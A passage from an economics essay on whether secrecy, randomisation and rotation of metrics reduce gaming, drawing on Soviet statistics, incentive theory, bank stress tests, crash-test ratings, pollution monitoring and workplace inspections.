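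Some of the pilots' comments were still readable. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey* quotes one who said that pilots falling asleep on the flight deck was a problem, and others who said radio frequencies were too crowded for safe contact with controllers. Nobody has shown that the delay caused an accident. It more certainly prevented outside researchers, for three years, from comparing the pilots' answers with the official figures, and afterwards they could do so only with damaged data.

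### The Soviet census and infant deaths

The Soviet government went much further with its census of January 1937, which counted about 162 million people. Stalin had announced a population of 168 million for the end of 1933, and planners had expected about 180 million by 1937. Millions had died in the famine of 1932–33, and an honest count made the loss hard to hide. In September 1937 the government annulled the census, claiming that its organisers had violated the basic principles of statistics. The authorities arrested and shot several officials who had run it.

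The country held another census in January 1939 and published a total of 170.6 million. Demographers who later studied the archives concluded that officials had inflated it. The 1939 census staff knew what had happened to their predecessors and roughly what total the leadership wanted, so suppressing the accurate 1937 figure had made the 1939 figure less reliable. Historians could not publish the 1937 results until around 1990.

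The suppression of infant mortality figures in the 1970s was less violent. Officially, the number of Soviet babies who died before their first birthday rose from 22.9 per 1,000 in 1971 to 27.9 in 1974, an extraordinary increase for an industrial country in peacetime. The government then stopped publishing the national rate until 1986, without a convincing public explanation. Figures published later showed that the recorded rate had passed 30 in the mid-1970s and fallen to 26 by 1985.

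Foreign researchers spent the intervening years trying to explain the increase. Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach, two American specialists on the Soviet Union, argued in 1980 that it was largely real and pointed to worsening conditions for mothers and babies. Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver argued in 1986 that much of it could reflect better recording of deaths, particularly in Central Asia. As with a plant's injury log, the count could rise because more babies were dying or because clerks were missing fewer of the deaths. Outsiders lacked the figures by region and by age at death that would have helped to separate the two. If recording was improving, withholding those figures also hid the improvement and made it look like a disastrous rise in deaths.

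### Who is kept ignorant, who still sees the figure, and when it comes out

These cases suggest judging any proposal to withhold a figure by who will be kept ignorant, who will still see it, and whether the authority will release it later.

| Figure | Who could not see it | Who still could | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong's national income | Everyone, including the government | Nobody | First estimates in 1973, going back to 1966 |
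| Hong Kong's five-year forecast | The public | Officials and the Legislative Council | Main spending figures in 1970 |
| NASA's pilot survey | The public | NASA, and later a House committee | Redacted data after three years |
| Soviet census of 1937 | The public and most researchers | The leadership and some officials | Around 1990 |
| Soviet infant mortality after 1974 | The public and most researchers | The leadership and some officials | From 1986 |

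Withholding a statistic can reduce gaming only if it is kept from people who would distort it, or from people whose rewards would give others a reason to distort it. Cowperthwaite's refusal met this condition, because London and the Council could not hold the government to a growth figure that nobody had. Airline passengers could not alter what pilots had told NASA, so keeping the results from them protected the airlines' reputation without making the data more accurate. China's regulator kept its death ceilings but stopped publishing the figures, a particularly bad combination because officials remained under pressure and outsiders could no longer check the figures.

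If nobody sees the figure, the authority cannot exploit private knowledge of it, but nobody can learn from it either. That may be tolerable for a broad summary such as national income if the government has other ways of detecting trouble, but it would be reckless for a plant's count of corroded valves. When the authority keeps the figure to itself, somebody independent needs to see it too, as the House committee did with NASA's data. Otherwise, the authority can hide its own failures and justify the secrecy as a safeguard.

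Publishing withheld statistics later lets outsiders check whether the reason for withholding them was honest. This works best if the authority sets the release date before it knows the result, since an official who can choose the date will tend to wait for a good year. Even without a fixed date, the order of events is useful evidence about motives. Cowperthwaite objected to national income figures before there was an official result to be embarrassed by, while the Soviet government suppressed its census after seeing the total. But Cowperthwaite's early objection doesn't prove good faith, because the figures would have helped others judge his policies.

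A company could pass the test with its near-miss reports by keeping each plant's reports from whoever decides bonuses, letting safety engineers and an outside auditor read all of them, and committing in advance to publish the company-wide total a year later. Publishing totals for individual plants would be riskier, because a manager who expected an embarrassing comparison next year would have a reason to discourage reports now.

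## Does keeping the scoring rule secret reduce gaming?

A company can show its managers all their results, such as injuries, vessel inspections and overdue repairs at every plant, without revealing how much each one counts towards their bonus. Managers who don't know which figure will decide their bonus then have a reason to attend to all of them.

### From unseen examinations to hospital ratings

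In an 1830 plan for selecting civil servants by examination, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates should not know which topics would come up. Those who knew could skip the rest, while keeping them from knowing would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites this as an early case for opacity. This opacity was limited, because candidates could study the whole syllabus and would not know only which part the examiners would pick.

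In a 2004 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood proposed something similar for English hospitals. The National Health Service scored hospitals on published lists of precisely defined indicators, which the hospitals were gaming. Bevan and Hood wanted "more randomness in the assessment of performance", even though this would make the scoring less open. They compared it to an unseen examination, where the safest plan is to revise everything. The argument assumes that hospitals are cautious, because a hospital willing to gamble could still put all its effort into two indicators and hope that the assessors chose them.

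American law schools show how people respond to a fully published formula. The magazine U.S. News ranked the schools on reputation (40%), selectivity (25%), graduates' jobs (20%) and resources (15%). Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

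Precise ethics rules can be gamed in the same way. If a company bans gifts over £50, its suppliers can send £49 gifts. A ban on any gift that might look like an attempt to influence a decision gives them no limit to stay just under. Legal scholars have defended vague standards in tax law and contracts for similar reasons.

### Two tasks and a coin toss

Ederer and colleagues examined when the benefits of this kind of uncertainty outweigh its drawbacks. They extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an agent divides effort between several tasks. Their version has two tasks, and the principal can measure both. The agent finds one task slightly easier, and only the agent knows which.

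Suppose the plant manager has ten hours a week to divide between preventing slips and inspecting pressure vessels. Each hour earns 1.1 points if spent on slips and 1 point if spent on vessels. Head office wants both jobs done. If it announces that each task has a weight of one half, ten hours on slips earn 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, while an even split earns 0.5 × (5.5 + 5) = 5.25. The manager therefore never inspects a vessel, even though an hour on slips earns only 10% more.

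Now suppose that head office tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide which task counts, and ignores the other.

| Manager's plan | Pay if slips count | Pay if vessels count | Average pay | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours on slips | 11 | 0 | 5.5 | 1.66 |
| Five hours on each | 5.5 | 5 | 5.25 | 2.29 |

The last column is for a manager who dislikes risk. It uses the square root of pay as the money's worth to the manager, so each extra unit matters less than the one before. This manager prefers the even split by a wide margin, and would do best with about five and a quarter hours on slips. A manager who cares only about average pay would ignore the coin and still spend all ten hours on slips.

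To get this balance, head office would have to pay about 5% more to make the job equally attractive. The manager could count on 5.5 under the published weights, but the best plan under the coin toss is worth only as much to the manager as a guaranteed 5.25.

The example also assumes that the manager has no other income. With a fixed salary, a bad toss matters less, and the same manager goes back to spending all ten hours on slips once the salary exceeds about 52, or roughly ten times the average bonus. Many managers have bonuses that small relative to their salaries. A secret rule that governs only a small part of someone's pay may therefore do very little to reduce gaming, although some managers may be more cautious than the square root implies, and a promotion can be worth far more than a bonus.

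### Why not publish better weights?

If head office knew that slips were the manager's easier task, it could fix the problem openly by paying 0.5 a point for slips and 0.55 for vessels. The manager would then earn 0.55 an hour on either task and have no reason to avoid inspections. For a manager who is better at vessels, the two rates should be swapped.

If head office let managers choose between the two sets of rates, the manager who is better at slips would choose the rates meant for the other kind of manager, which pay 0.55 a point for slips, and earn 6.05 by working only on slips. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of rules will get both kinds of manager to work on both tasks as long as each rule pays a fixed, known rate per point.

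Their opaque scheme is a milder version of the coin toss. Chance decides which task earns the full rate β per point, and the other earns a fraction k of that rate. If λ is the cost to the agent of effort on the harder task relative to the easier one, and r is the agent's aversion to risk, the difference in effort between the two tasks is

gap = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

provided that the agent does some of both. Suppose the harder task costs 10% more effort (λ = 1.1), only the winning task earns anything (k = 0) and the rate β is 1. An agent with a risk aversion of 4, a value that Ederer and colleagues use in their own calculations, divides effort 53 to 47. With a risk aversion of 1 the division is 60 to 40, and below about 0.2 the agent abandons the harder task.

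Secrecy reduces gaming only if the two possible sets of weights differ enough for the harder task to pay better under at least one of them, which here means that k must be below 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If a company hints that its weights might be 52 and 48 or the reverse, nothing will change, because the easier task pays better either way. A larger β narrows the gap because the agent has more to lose from the toss, so higher stakes make this safeguard work better, even though they make most kinds of gaming worse.

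### When opacity wins and when it loses

Ederer and colleagues identify three situations in which a well-designed opaque scheme beats every published scheme with fixed rates, as long as the principal cares enough about balanced effort. In one, the agent only slightly prefers one task, so spreading effort across tasks is little burden. In another, the agent is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.

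The remaining situation is one where the random errors in the two measures are small or tend to move together. A score that combines both measures averages out some of the luck when errors are large and unrelated. In this situation it would remove little, so not much is lost by relying mostly on one measure chosen by a coin toss. As each of these situations becomes more extreme, the principal does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent preferred.

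Publishing the scoring rule is better if the agent isn't cautious enough to respond to secrecy, or if the principal's wish for balance is weaker than the agent's preference between the tasks. It is also better if the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, because it can simply pay more for the other one. This last condition matters a great deal for safety. BP's executives could have predicted that managers at Texas City would favour preventing cuts and falls over maintaining equipment, because the bonus plan encouraged this. The obvious thing to try would have been a published reward for maintenance.

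The case for secrecy also depends on considering only contracts with fixed rates. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently elaborate published contract could match any random one at lower cost, but they argue that such contracts are hard to describe and understand. Some may be simple, however. If head office announced that it would pay for whichever of the two results was worse, the manager in the example would spend about 4.8 hours on slips and 5.2 on vessels. Noise in the results would still make that rule risky for the manager.

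Keeping the scoring rule secret offers less protection against falsification. A manager who can fake slip records as easily as inspection records can fake both, and won't much care which of them counts. In the earlier example, a plant's score rose through both safety work and gaming. If it were uncertain whether that score would count, the expected reward would halve. A manager indifferent to risk would then halve both the work and the gaming, so the same share of the reported gain would be real.

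Choosing the scoring rule by coin toss also doesn't help with a task that leaves no record. Bentham's candidates had to revise the whole syllabus because an examiner could set a question on any part of it. But if a company can't measure whether supervisors intimidate people who complain, hiding the weights on the things it does measure won't make those supervisors behave better.

### What happened when people saw the formula

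There is more field evidence about rules that sort people than about rules that motivate them. Colombia's government used a formula to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes, and later disclosed it to local officials. According to research cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), the manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. The case shows how expensive disclosure can be, although the formula might have leaked anyway.

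The same three economists ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya in which they controlled who saw the rule. They modelled it on lending apps that set credit limits based on how people use their phones. Borrowers have learned to raise their limits by making certain calls and sending certain texts. The researchers weren't allowed to make loans, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid people for appearing to be a certain type of person. For example, a participant might be offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings in a week if the app predicted that they had a high income.

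The researchers first measured how easily people could change each habit by paying them directly to do it. Paying one US cent per text produced about 25 more texts a week from each person, whereas paying one cent for each person called during working hours produced about half an extra contact. People also differed in how easily they could game the app. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

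The researchers then used these estimates to design scoring rules that account for gaming. In their model, a person changes a behaviour by an amount equal to the weight the rule gives it divided by how hard it is to fake. If a rule relies heavily on outgoing texts, people will send many more of them. Their method therefore gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake, even if those habits were the best predictors before people had a reason to fake them. Frankel and Kartik use the same logic when they advise underweighting a score that people can manipulate.

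In the secret version of the test, participants knew only which trait the app was meant to guess and the general kinds of data it used. In the disclosed version, they also got the formula in plain language (for example, a deduction of 1 shilling for every ten texts sent) and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. According to the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later took part in the secret version for that trait.

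Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) report in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that disclosure reduced the performance of ordinary scoring rules by 23% (margin of error about ±12 percentage points). Rules designed to account for gaming lost 9.3% (about ±8 points). Secrecy therefore helped, but the better design removed more than half of the loss from disclosure.

The benefit of secrecy may not last as long outside an experiment. Participants in Kenya faced a new challenge each week and had little time to work out a hidden rule, while a lender's rule may be in use for years. The phone data also predicted income poorly, with a dozen phone habits explaining only about 2% of the variation in people's incomes in the 2020 version of the study. And the experiment provides little evidence on whether opacity makes people divide their effort sensibly, because the researchers wanted to identify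 high earners and did not care how many texts anyone sent. An organisation choosing whom to promote has a similar aim, but one trying to get pressure vessels inspected needs to change what people do.

### The dispute over bank stress tests

The most important current argument about a secret scoring rule concerns American banks. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests whether large banks could survive an imaginary severe recession. It feeds data about each bank into its own models, which estimate the bank's losses and income. Since 2020 the result has helped to set how much capital, mainly shareholders' money, a bank must hold against losses:

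buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + a year's planned dividends

All three are percentages of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.5% has a buffer of 3%. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, the buffer is $30 billion.

The regulator wants banks to survive real recessions, and it uses projected losses as its metric. Suppose its models project losses of 6% on one kind of loan and 4% on another that is just as risky. A bank that knew this could move $50 billion from the first kind to the second and reduce its projected losses by $1 billion without becoming any safer. For years the Federal Reserve published the recession scenarios and a partial description of the models, including their key variables, but not enough detail for banks to reproduce the results.

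Secrecy can also discourage lending that a regulator would welcome. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, a bank that doesn't know how the regulator's model will treat an investment may avoid it, even when the investment would benefit society. The bank can thus respond to uncertainty by investing less, whereas the agent in Ederer and colleagues' model spreads effort more evenly. Because secrecy deters both gaming and good investment, the best policy depends on whether gaming or the lost investment would do more harm. Leitner and Williams find that a regulator that can also adjust the pass mark should not keep its model secret when it is sufficiently uncertain about the bank it is testing.

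In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's Board voted six to one to propose publishing its bank stress test models. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out an annual process for public comment on the scenarios and any material change to the models. The published documents would include the equations and coefficients a bank would need to calculate its own result. Governor Michael Barr, who voted against the proposal, warned that the changes would weaken the test and make it easier for banks to game.

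The Board's own staff recognised part of this danger. Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, warned that publication could contribute to a "model monoculture", in which every bank relies on the regulator's model and they may all miss the same risk. They also warned that waiting for public comments could delay changes to the models while risks built up in areas that the test treats leniently. They weighed these risks against greater confidence that the test is fair, suggestions from academics and analysts, easier planning for banks, and better information for investors. The memo does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so it doesn't show whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

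The banks' main argument is legal and has little to do with gaming. The Bank Policy Institute (2026) and five other associations wrote that the Federal Reserve's models have the force of law because they impose binding capital requirements. They argue that the Federal Reserve must therefore publish the models and invite comments, under both the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, and the constitutional right to due process. They had already sued over the issue, and the case is on hold because the Federal Reserve promised reforms. They now want the Federal Reserve to consult the public on every change to the models, including minor ones.

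The legal argument isn't wrong just because banks benefit from knowing how to lower their requirements. An employee who dislikes a secret bonus formula can look for another job, whereas a bank can't choose a different central bank. A secret rule is therefore harder to justify when a public authority enforces it, even if secrecy reduces gaming.

The proposal would keep one element of Bentham's examination, since banks would know the marking scheme in advance but not the exact questions. The test starts from a bank's balance sheet on a fixed date, which the Federal Reserve proposes to move from 31 December to 30 September. It would publish the scenarios for comment around 15 October, too late for a bank to change the balance sheet under test. The associations want to keep the December date, but under their timetable the scenarios would also come out afterwards, on about 5 January.

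This gives less protection when banks can predict the scenario, and the proposal would make it easier to predict. The Federal Reserve already publishes guides to how it sets two of the 28 variables in the main scenario, the unemployment rate and house prices relative to income. It would add guides for seven more, including share prices and commercial property prices, and publish the method behind the rest. A bank could then make a reasonable guess at the next scenario and prepare months ahead.

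The dispute has not yet produced evidence about whether publication leads to gaming. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve said it would run that year's test largely with the 2025 models while it reviewed comments. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reports that the Board voted the same month to keep existing capital buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said waiting would let the Board correct any deficiencies in the models first. The buffers in force in late 2026 therefore still come from tests run before banks could read the models in full.

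The first requirements based on published models will be more informative. If banks have been gaming the models, they should have shifted towards loans with low projected losses, and those loans should later lose more than projected. The shift alone would not show gaming, since banks may sensibly move away from loans whose high projected losses are accurate.

### Leaks, favouritism and unchecked errors

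Scoring rules are hard to keep secret, because people can learn about them from the results they produce. Suppose head office scores plants on inspections and injury prevention but hides the weights. One plant gets 80 for inspections, 50 for injury prevention and 71 overall. Another gets 60, 90 and 69. If the two managers compare scores, they have two equations with two unknowns, and can work out in a few minutes that the weights are 70% and 30%. A more complicated formula would take them longer, but they get more data to work with every year.

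Collecting the data can also give the rule away. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer, without needing to be told how the answer might be used. Manheim adds that people who run a secret metric may leak it on purpose if their own superiors judge them by the results. For example, a regional director might help favoured plants score well. Once a rule has partly leaked, well-connected managers have an advantage over honest outsiders. Manheim concludes that secret metrics work best when used once and then changed.

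Secrecy also takes away guidance. A new manager who sees that overdue repairs carry a lot of weight in a published metric learns that the company considers them important. If the metric is hidden, that manager has to learn the company's goals some other way. Manheim warns that people who don't understand the goal will see the rewards as arbitrary and won't respond to them. This is a bigger problem for ethics than for preventing injuries, because everyone at the plant knows what an injury is, but staff may disagree in good faith about whether a sales team should walk away from a profitable contract with a questionable customer.

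A principal that keeps its weights secret can also change them to suit its favourites. With the weights at 70% and 30%, the first plant in the example beats the second by 71 to 69. If head office sees the marks and then chooses 60% and 40%, the second plant wins by 72 to 68. Either set of weights would seem reasonable. Ederer and colleagues show that choosing the weights afterwards can in theory encourage balance even more strongly than a coin toss, because a principal trying to save money will tend to put less weight on whatever the agent has overdone. But the principal in their model has no favourites. A real company could limit favouritism by giving the weights to an outside auditor before the year begins and publishing them after it ends. It would need new weights each year, because managers would know the old ones.

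The designers of a secret rule may also miss its errors. In September 2025 the Federal Reserve agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank challenged it, and it made matching changes to two of its models for the 2026 test. One change reduced the losses that the test assumes on certain loans. Morgan Stanley made its challenge without seeing the full models, and publishing them should help banks find more such errors. But banks have an incentive to report only the errors that raise their requirements. Corrections could therefore gradually make the test easier unless researchers with no stake in the result also study the models closely.

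Computer security specialists have argued about the same question for much longer. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy as the main defence, because attackers can still find the flaw and fewer people who would help fix it are looking for it. The comparison with metrics is imperfect, because programmers can often repair a software flaw once somebody reports it, but a company may know that its injury log misses unreported injuries and have no better measure.

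Cryptography offers a useful way to decide what to hide. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not cause trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Its users keep only a key secret, and they can replace the key if it leaks. A company could publish what it expects of its plants and how it scores them, and hide only which records an auditor will ask to see. If that list leaks, the auditor can choose other records without changing the rules.

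## Does changing or randomising what is measured reduce gaming?

An auditor who asks for different records at every visit is using randomisation. Randomisation, rotation and choosing the weights afterwards all make some kinds of gaming harder, but not others.

| Change | Example at the chemical plant | Gaming it hinders | Gaming it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the metric | Overdue repairs instead of injuries | Tricks that suit the old definition | New tricks, once people learn the new definition |
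| Replacing items within it | New audit questions each year | Rehearsing the answers | Neglect of anything the questions never cover |
| Random time, place or records | An inspection on a date drawn by lot | Tidying up for the visit and, if the penalty is large enough, false entries | Neglect of anything an inspector can't see |
| Weights fixed afterwards | A decision in January about last year's measures | Putting all effort into one measure | Falsifying every measure |

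All of these changes make it less worthwhile to prepare for one particular measure. Suppose it would take the plant manager 5,000 worth of effort to work out how to word accident reports so that fewer injuries count, and this would then earn an extra 2,000 a year in bonuses. The manager comes out ahead if the company keeps the metric for three years, but not if it replaces the metric after two. The same is true of honest safety work. A machine guard that costs the manager 5,000 and earns 2,000 a year also loses money if the reward stops after two years. Rotation therefore helps only if the new metric still rewards the guard but not the reworded reports.

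### New crash tests and new exam questions

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. By 2012 nearly every model had the top rating in the IIHS's established frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these top-rated cars involved less of the front than the test did.

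IIHS therefore added a "small overlap" test, in which only 25% of the car's width, always on the driver's side, hits the barrier. At first, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. Thirteen manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

That year IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger side than on the driver's side. Four of the seven models had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side, although the structures of two of those four looked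 the same on both sides even with the bumper covers off.

A further check suggests that manufacturers were responding to the small overlap test, although some asymmetry is unavoidable because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. IIHS repeated its older 40% test on the passenger side of two of the models, including the RAV4, and both did well. Many cars are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so manufacturers had less reason to strengthen both sides against it.

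It would be harsh to call this gaming. The passenger seat is often empty, and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. Drivers also benefited. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) estimates that a driver in a good-rated vehicle is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than one in a poor-rated vehicle. Still, front-seat passengers in a RAV4 had less protection than its good rating suggested.

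IIHS later required a good or acceptable passenger-side result for its highest award for 2018 models. According to *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*, 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first group did well, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. IIHS announced the new test and kept the old one. Strict rotation, in which the passenger test replaced the driver test, might also have worked, because a manufacturer is unlikely to remove a stronger door pillar from a finished design. By contrast, a weekly inspection round could lapse as soon as the company stopped counting it.

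The 2016 tests also show that an unexpected check can reveal weaknesses that a good score misses. Manufacturers designed those seven SUVs without knowing that anyone would run this crash on the passenger side. Once IIHS announced the rating, manufacturers could prepare for the passenger-side test too, so IIHS would have needed another unfamiliar crash to get the same kind of information again.

School tests already use new questions every year, which would have stopped the contractors in Texarkana from teaching the answers. But teachers can still predict which skills the questions will cover. In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, Jennings and Bearak (2014) studied results on individual questions in three American states' maths and reading tests, from the period when schools were judged by their pupils' scores under the No Child Left Behind Act. The tests repeatedly covered a small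 number of skills from the official curriculum and consistently left others out. Pupils did better on skills that had made up a larger share of earlier tests.

Jennings and Bearak take this as a sign that teachers concentrated on what they expected to be tested. Another possible explanation is that test writers favour the skills that matter most in a subject, which good teachers would emphasise anyway. Either way, pupils' scores on those tests probably overstated how well they knew the rest of the curriculum.

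New questions about the same few skills are a weak form of rotation. A company that rewrites its ethics quiz every year but always asks about gifts and never about retaliation learns only whether staff know the rules on gifts. Manheim adds that people who know which types of question usually come up have an unfair advantage even when every question is new. Holding some questions back, as designers of AI tests sometimes do, is weak for the same reason if the hidden questions closely resemble the public ones.

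### Monitored and unmonitored days

The best evidence about predictable timing comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Counties with too much fine-particle pollution can face tighter rules for their factories and lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring sites sample the air on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites on both sampled and unsampled days.

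Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the unmonitored days in between, which all had about the same level. Weekends can't explain the pattern, because a six-day monitoring cycle falls on each day of the week in turn. The gap did not appear around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. It also disappeared after a monitoring site shut down.

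The average is small because most counties had little reason to act most of the time. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's readings had exceeded the annual limit, and there was almost none when the air had recently been clean. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. They were about 10% more likely to issue a warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. Warnings can't be the whole explanation, because the monitoring schedule influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 in the data.

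Some industries can also adjust more easily than others. Large gaps were more common in counties with a lot of wood product manufacturing, an industry whose plants run at roughly 60% of capacity and can shift work to another day. Coal power stations often run around the clock, and reducing their output for a single day would be expensive.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been measured and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been emitting less on the one day in six that was monitored, without emitting more the next day to make up for it. If so, the monitors accurately recorded air that was 1.6% cleaner, but the air people breathed over the whole six days was only about 0.27% cleaner.

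Randomising the sampling dates could reduce gaming, but Zou doubts that it would be practical. The usual method requires people to collect filters in the field and analyse them in a laboratory, so local officials, who also have a reason to game the schedule, would need some notice. Sampling more often may work better. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou found a significant response at those far from any daily monitor. By the agency's 1993 estimates, daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six. Across some 600 sites, the less frequent schedule saved about $12 million a year.

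Random dates would also fail if the people under scrutiny could switch off the monitor. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether pollution monitors stopped working at convenient times. One in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. After testing more than 1,300 monitors, they found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that showed a similar pattern. A company that picks inspection dates at random should be suspicious of a plant that repeatedly postpones, and could count a missed inspection as failed unless the plant can document the reason.

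### Inspections by lottery and without warning

Inspectors often visit workplaces where something has just gone wrong, and many of these would have improved without an inspection, as a site often does after an unlucky year. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can therefore be highly inaccurate. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which allowed a fairer comparison.

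*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% fall in injury rates (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and a 26% fall in the cost of injuries, with no sign of harm to employment or sales. Because minor injuries cost little, the fall in costs is some reassurance that employers had not simply stopped recording them.

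A larger study, of 13,251 workplaces eligible for a federal inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010, found a smaller effect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect of an inspection may be larger, since about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years. The summary estimates that each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries. At about $3,400 per inspection, that would be roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

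Neither study compared random visits with visits on a known date. They also couldn't measure the main benefit people expect from a lottery, which is that everyone who might be chosen behaves better. Inspected and uninspected workplaces had the same chance of being chosen, so any deterrent effect would have reduced injuries in both groups.

Hospital regulators have put a lot of faith in inspections with little or no notice. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in 2006 on the premise that it was the "right thing to do", according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a plan for an Australian study. Australia held a trial of short-notice visits in 2017 and then made them compulsory for every public and private hospital.

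In a Danish trial, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. The unannounced visits did not detect more failures to meet the accreditation standards.

The trial could have missed a moderate difference, because a simple comparison of 12 hospitals with 11 can reliably detect only a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. A gap that size would move an average hospital down to about the 12th percentile. Seven of the 30 hospitals invited declined to take part, and some of them may have relied on advance warning. Alternatively, the hospitals that took part may have had little to hide, or little they could fix before a visit.

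Unannounced inspections should matter most when people can quickly and easily change what an inspector sees. A garment factory can hang up its fire extinguishers in an hour, as a worker said Ali Enterprises did on audit days, and a wood plant can move a day's production. A hospital that lacks trained staff or a working system for tracking infections can't fix that in a few weeks. For problems like these, an announced visit will find much the same as an unannounced one and is easier to organise.

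### How much auditing does deterrence take?

A manager who knows which records the auditors will read can safely hide an incident in the others. When the auditors choose records at random, the temptation to hide an incident depends on the chance of getting caught and the penalty. Suppose that hiding an incident lets the manager keep a bonus of 10,000, and that the auditors examine 5% of records and find 80% of the hidden incidents in them. The chance of getting caught is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. If the auditors catch the manager, the company withholds the bonus and also imposes a penalty.

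Hiding the incident brings a 96% chance of keeping 10,000, which is worth 9,600 on average, and a 4% chance of paying the penalty. To make hiding a losing bet, the penalty must exceed 9,600/0.04, or 240,000. In general,

penalty > bonus × (1 − p)/p

where p is the chance of getting caught.

| Share of records audited | Chance of getting caught | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 240,000 |
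| 10% | 8% | 115,000 |
| 25% | 20% | 40,000 |
| 50% | 40% | 15,000 |

Few employers could collect 240,000 from a plant manager, so the heaviest realistic penalty is often dismissal. If losing the job would cost the manager 60,000, the chance of getting caught has to be more than one in seven to deter gaming, which means auditing about 18% of records.

This calculation assumes a manager who cares only about money, knows the odds and hides a single incident. Most managers have some scruples and many dislike risk, so a smaller penalty would probably deter them. If a manager had to hide ten incidents to earn the same bonus, a 5% audit would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one, and a penalty of about 20,000 would be enough. Random audits therefore deter large-scale concealment much more easily than a single omission, such as reporting twelve injuries instead of thirteen.

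The auditors also need to sample from something the manager doesn't control. An injury that never reached the log won't appear in any sample of log entries, however random. The auditors could instead draw shifts at random and ask the people who worked them whether anyone got hurt. (Chance can also decide which auditor visits which plant, in case some auditors are more lenient than others.)

### When should an inspector announce the check?

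If checks are rare and penalties are low, random checks may deter nobody. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, gives the example of a road with few police officers and small fines. If drivers don't know where the officers are, the risk of a fine on any one stretch is too low to deter them, so they speed everywhere. If the police announce which stretch they are watching, drivers at least slow down there.

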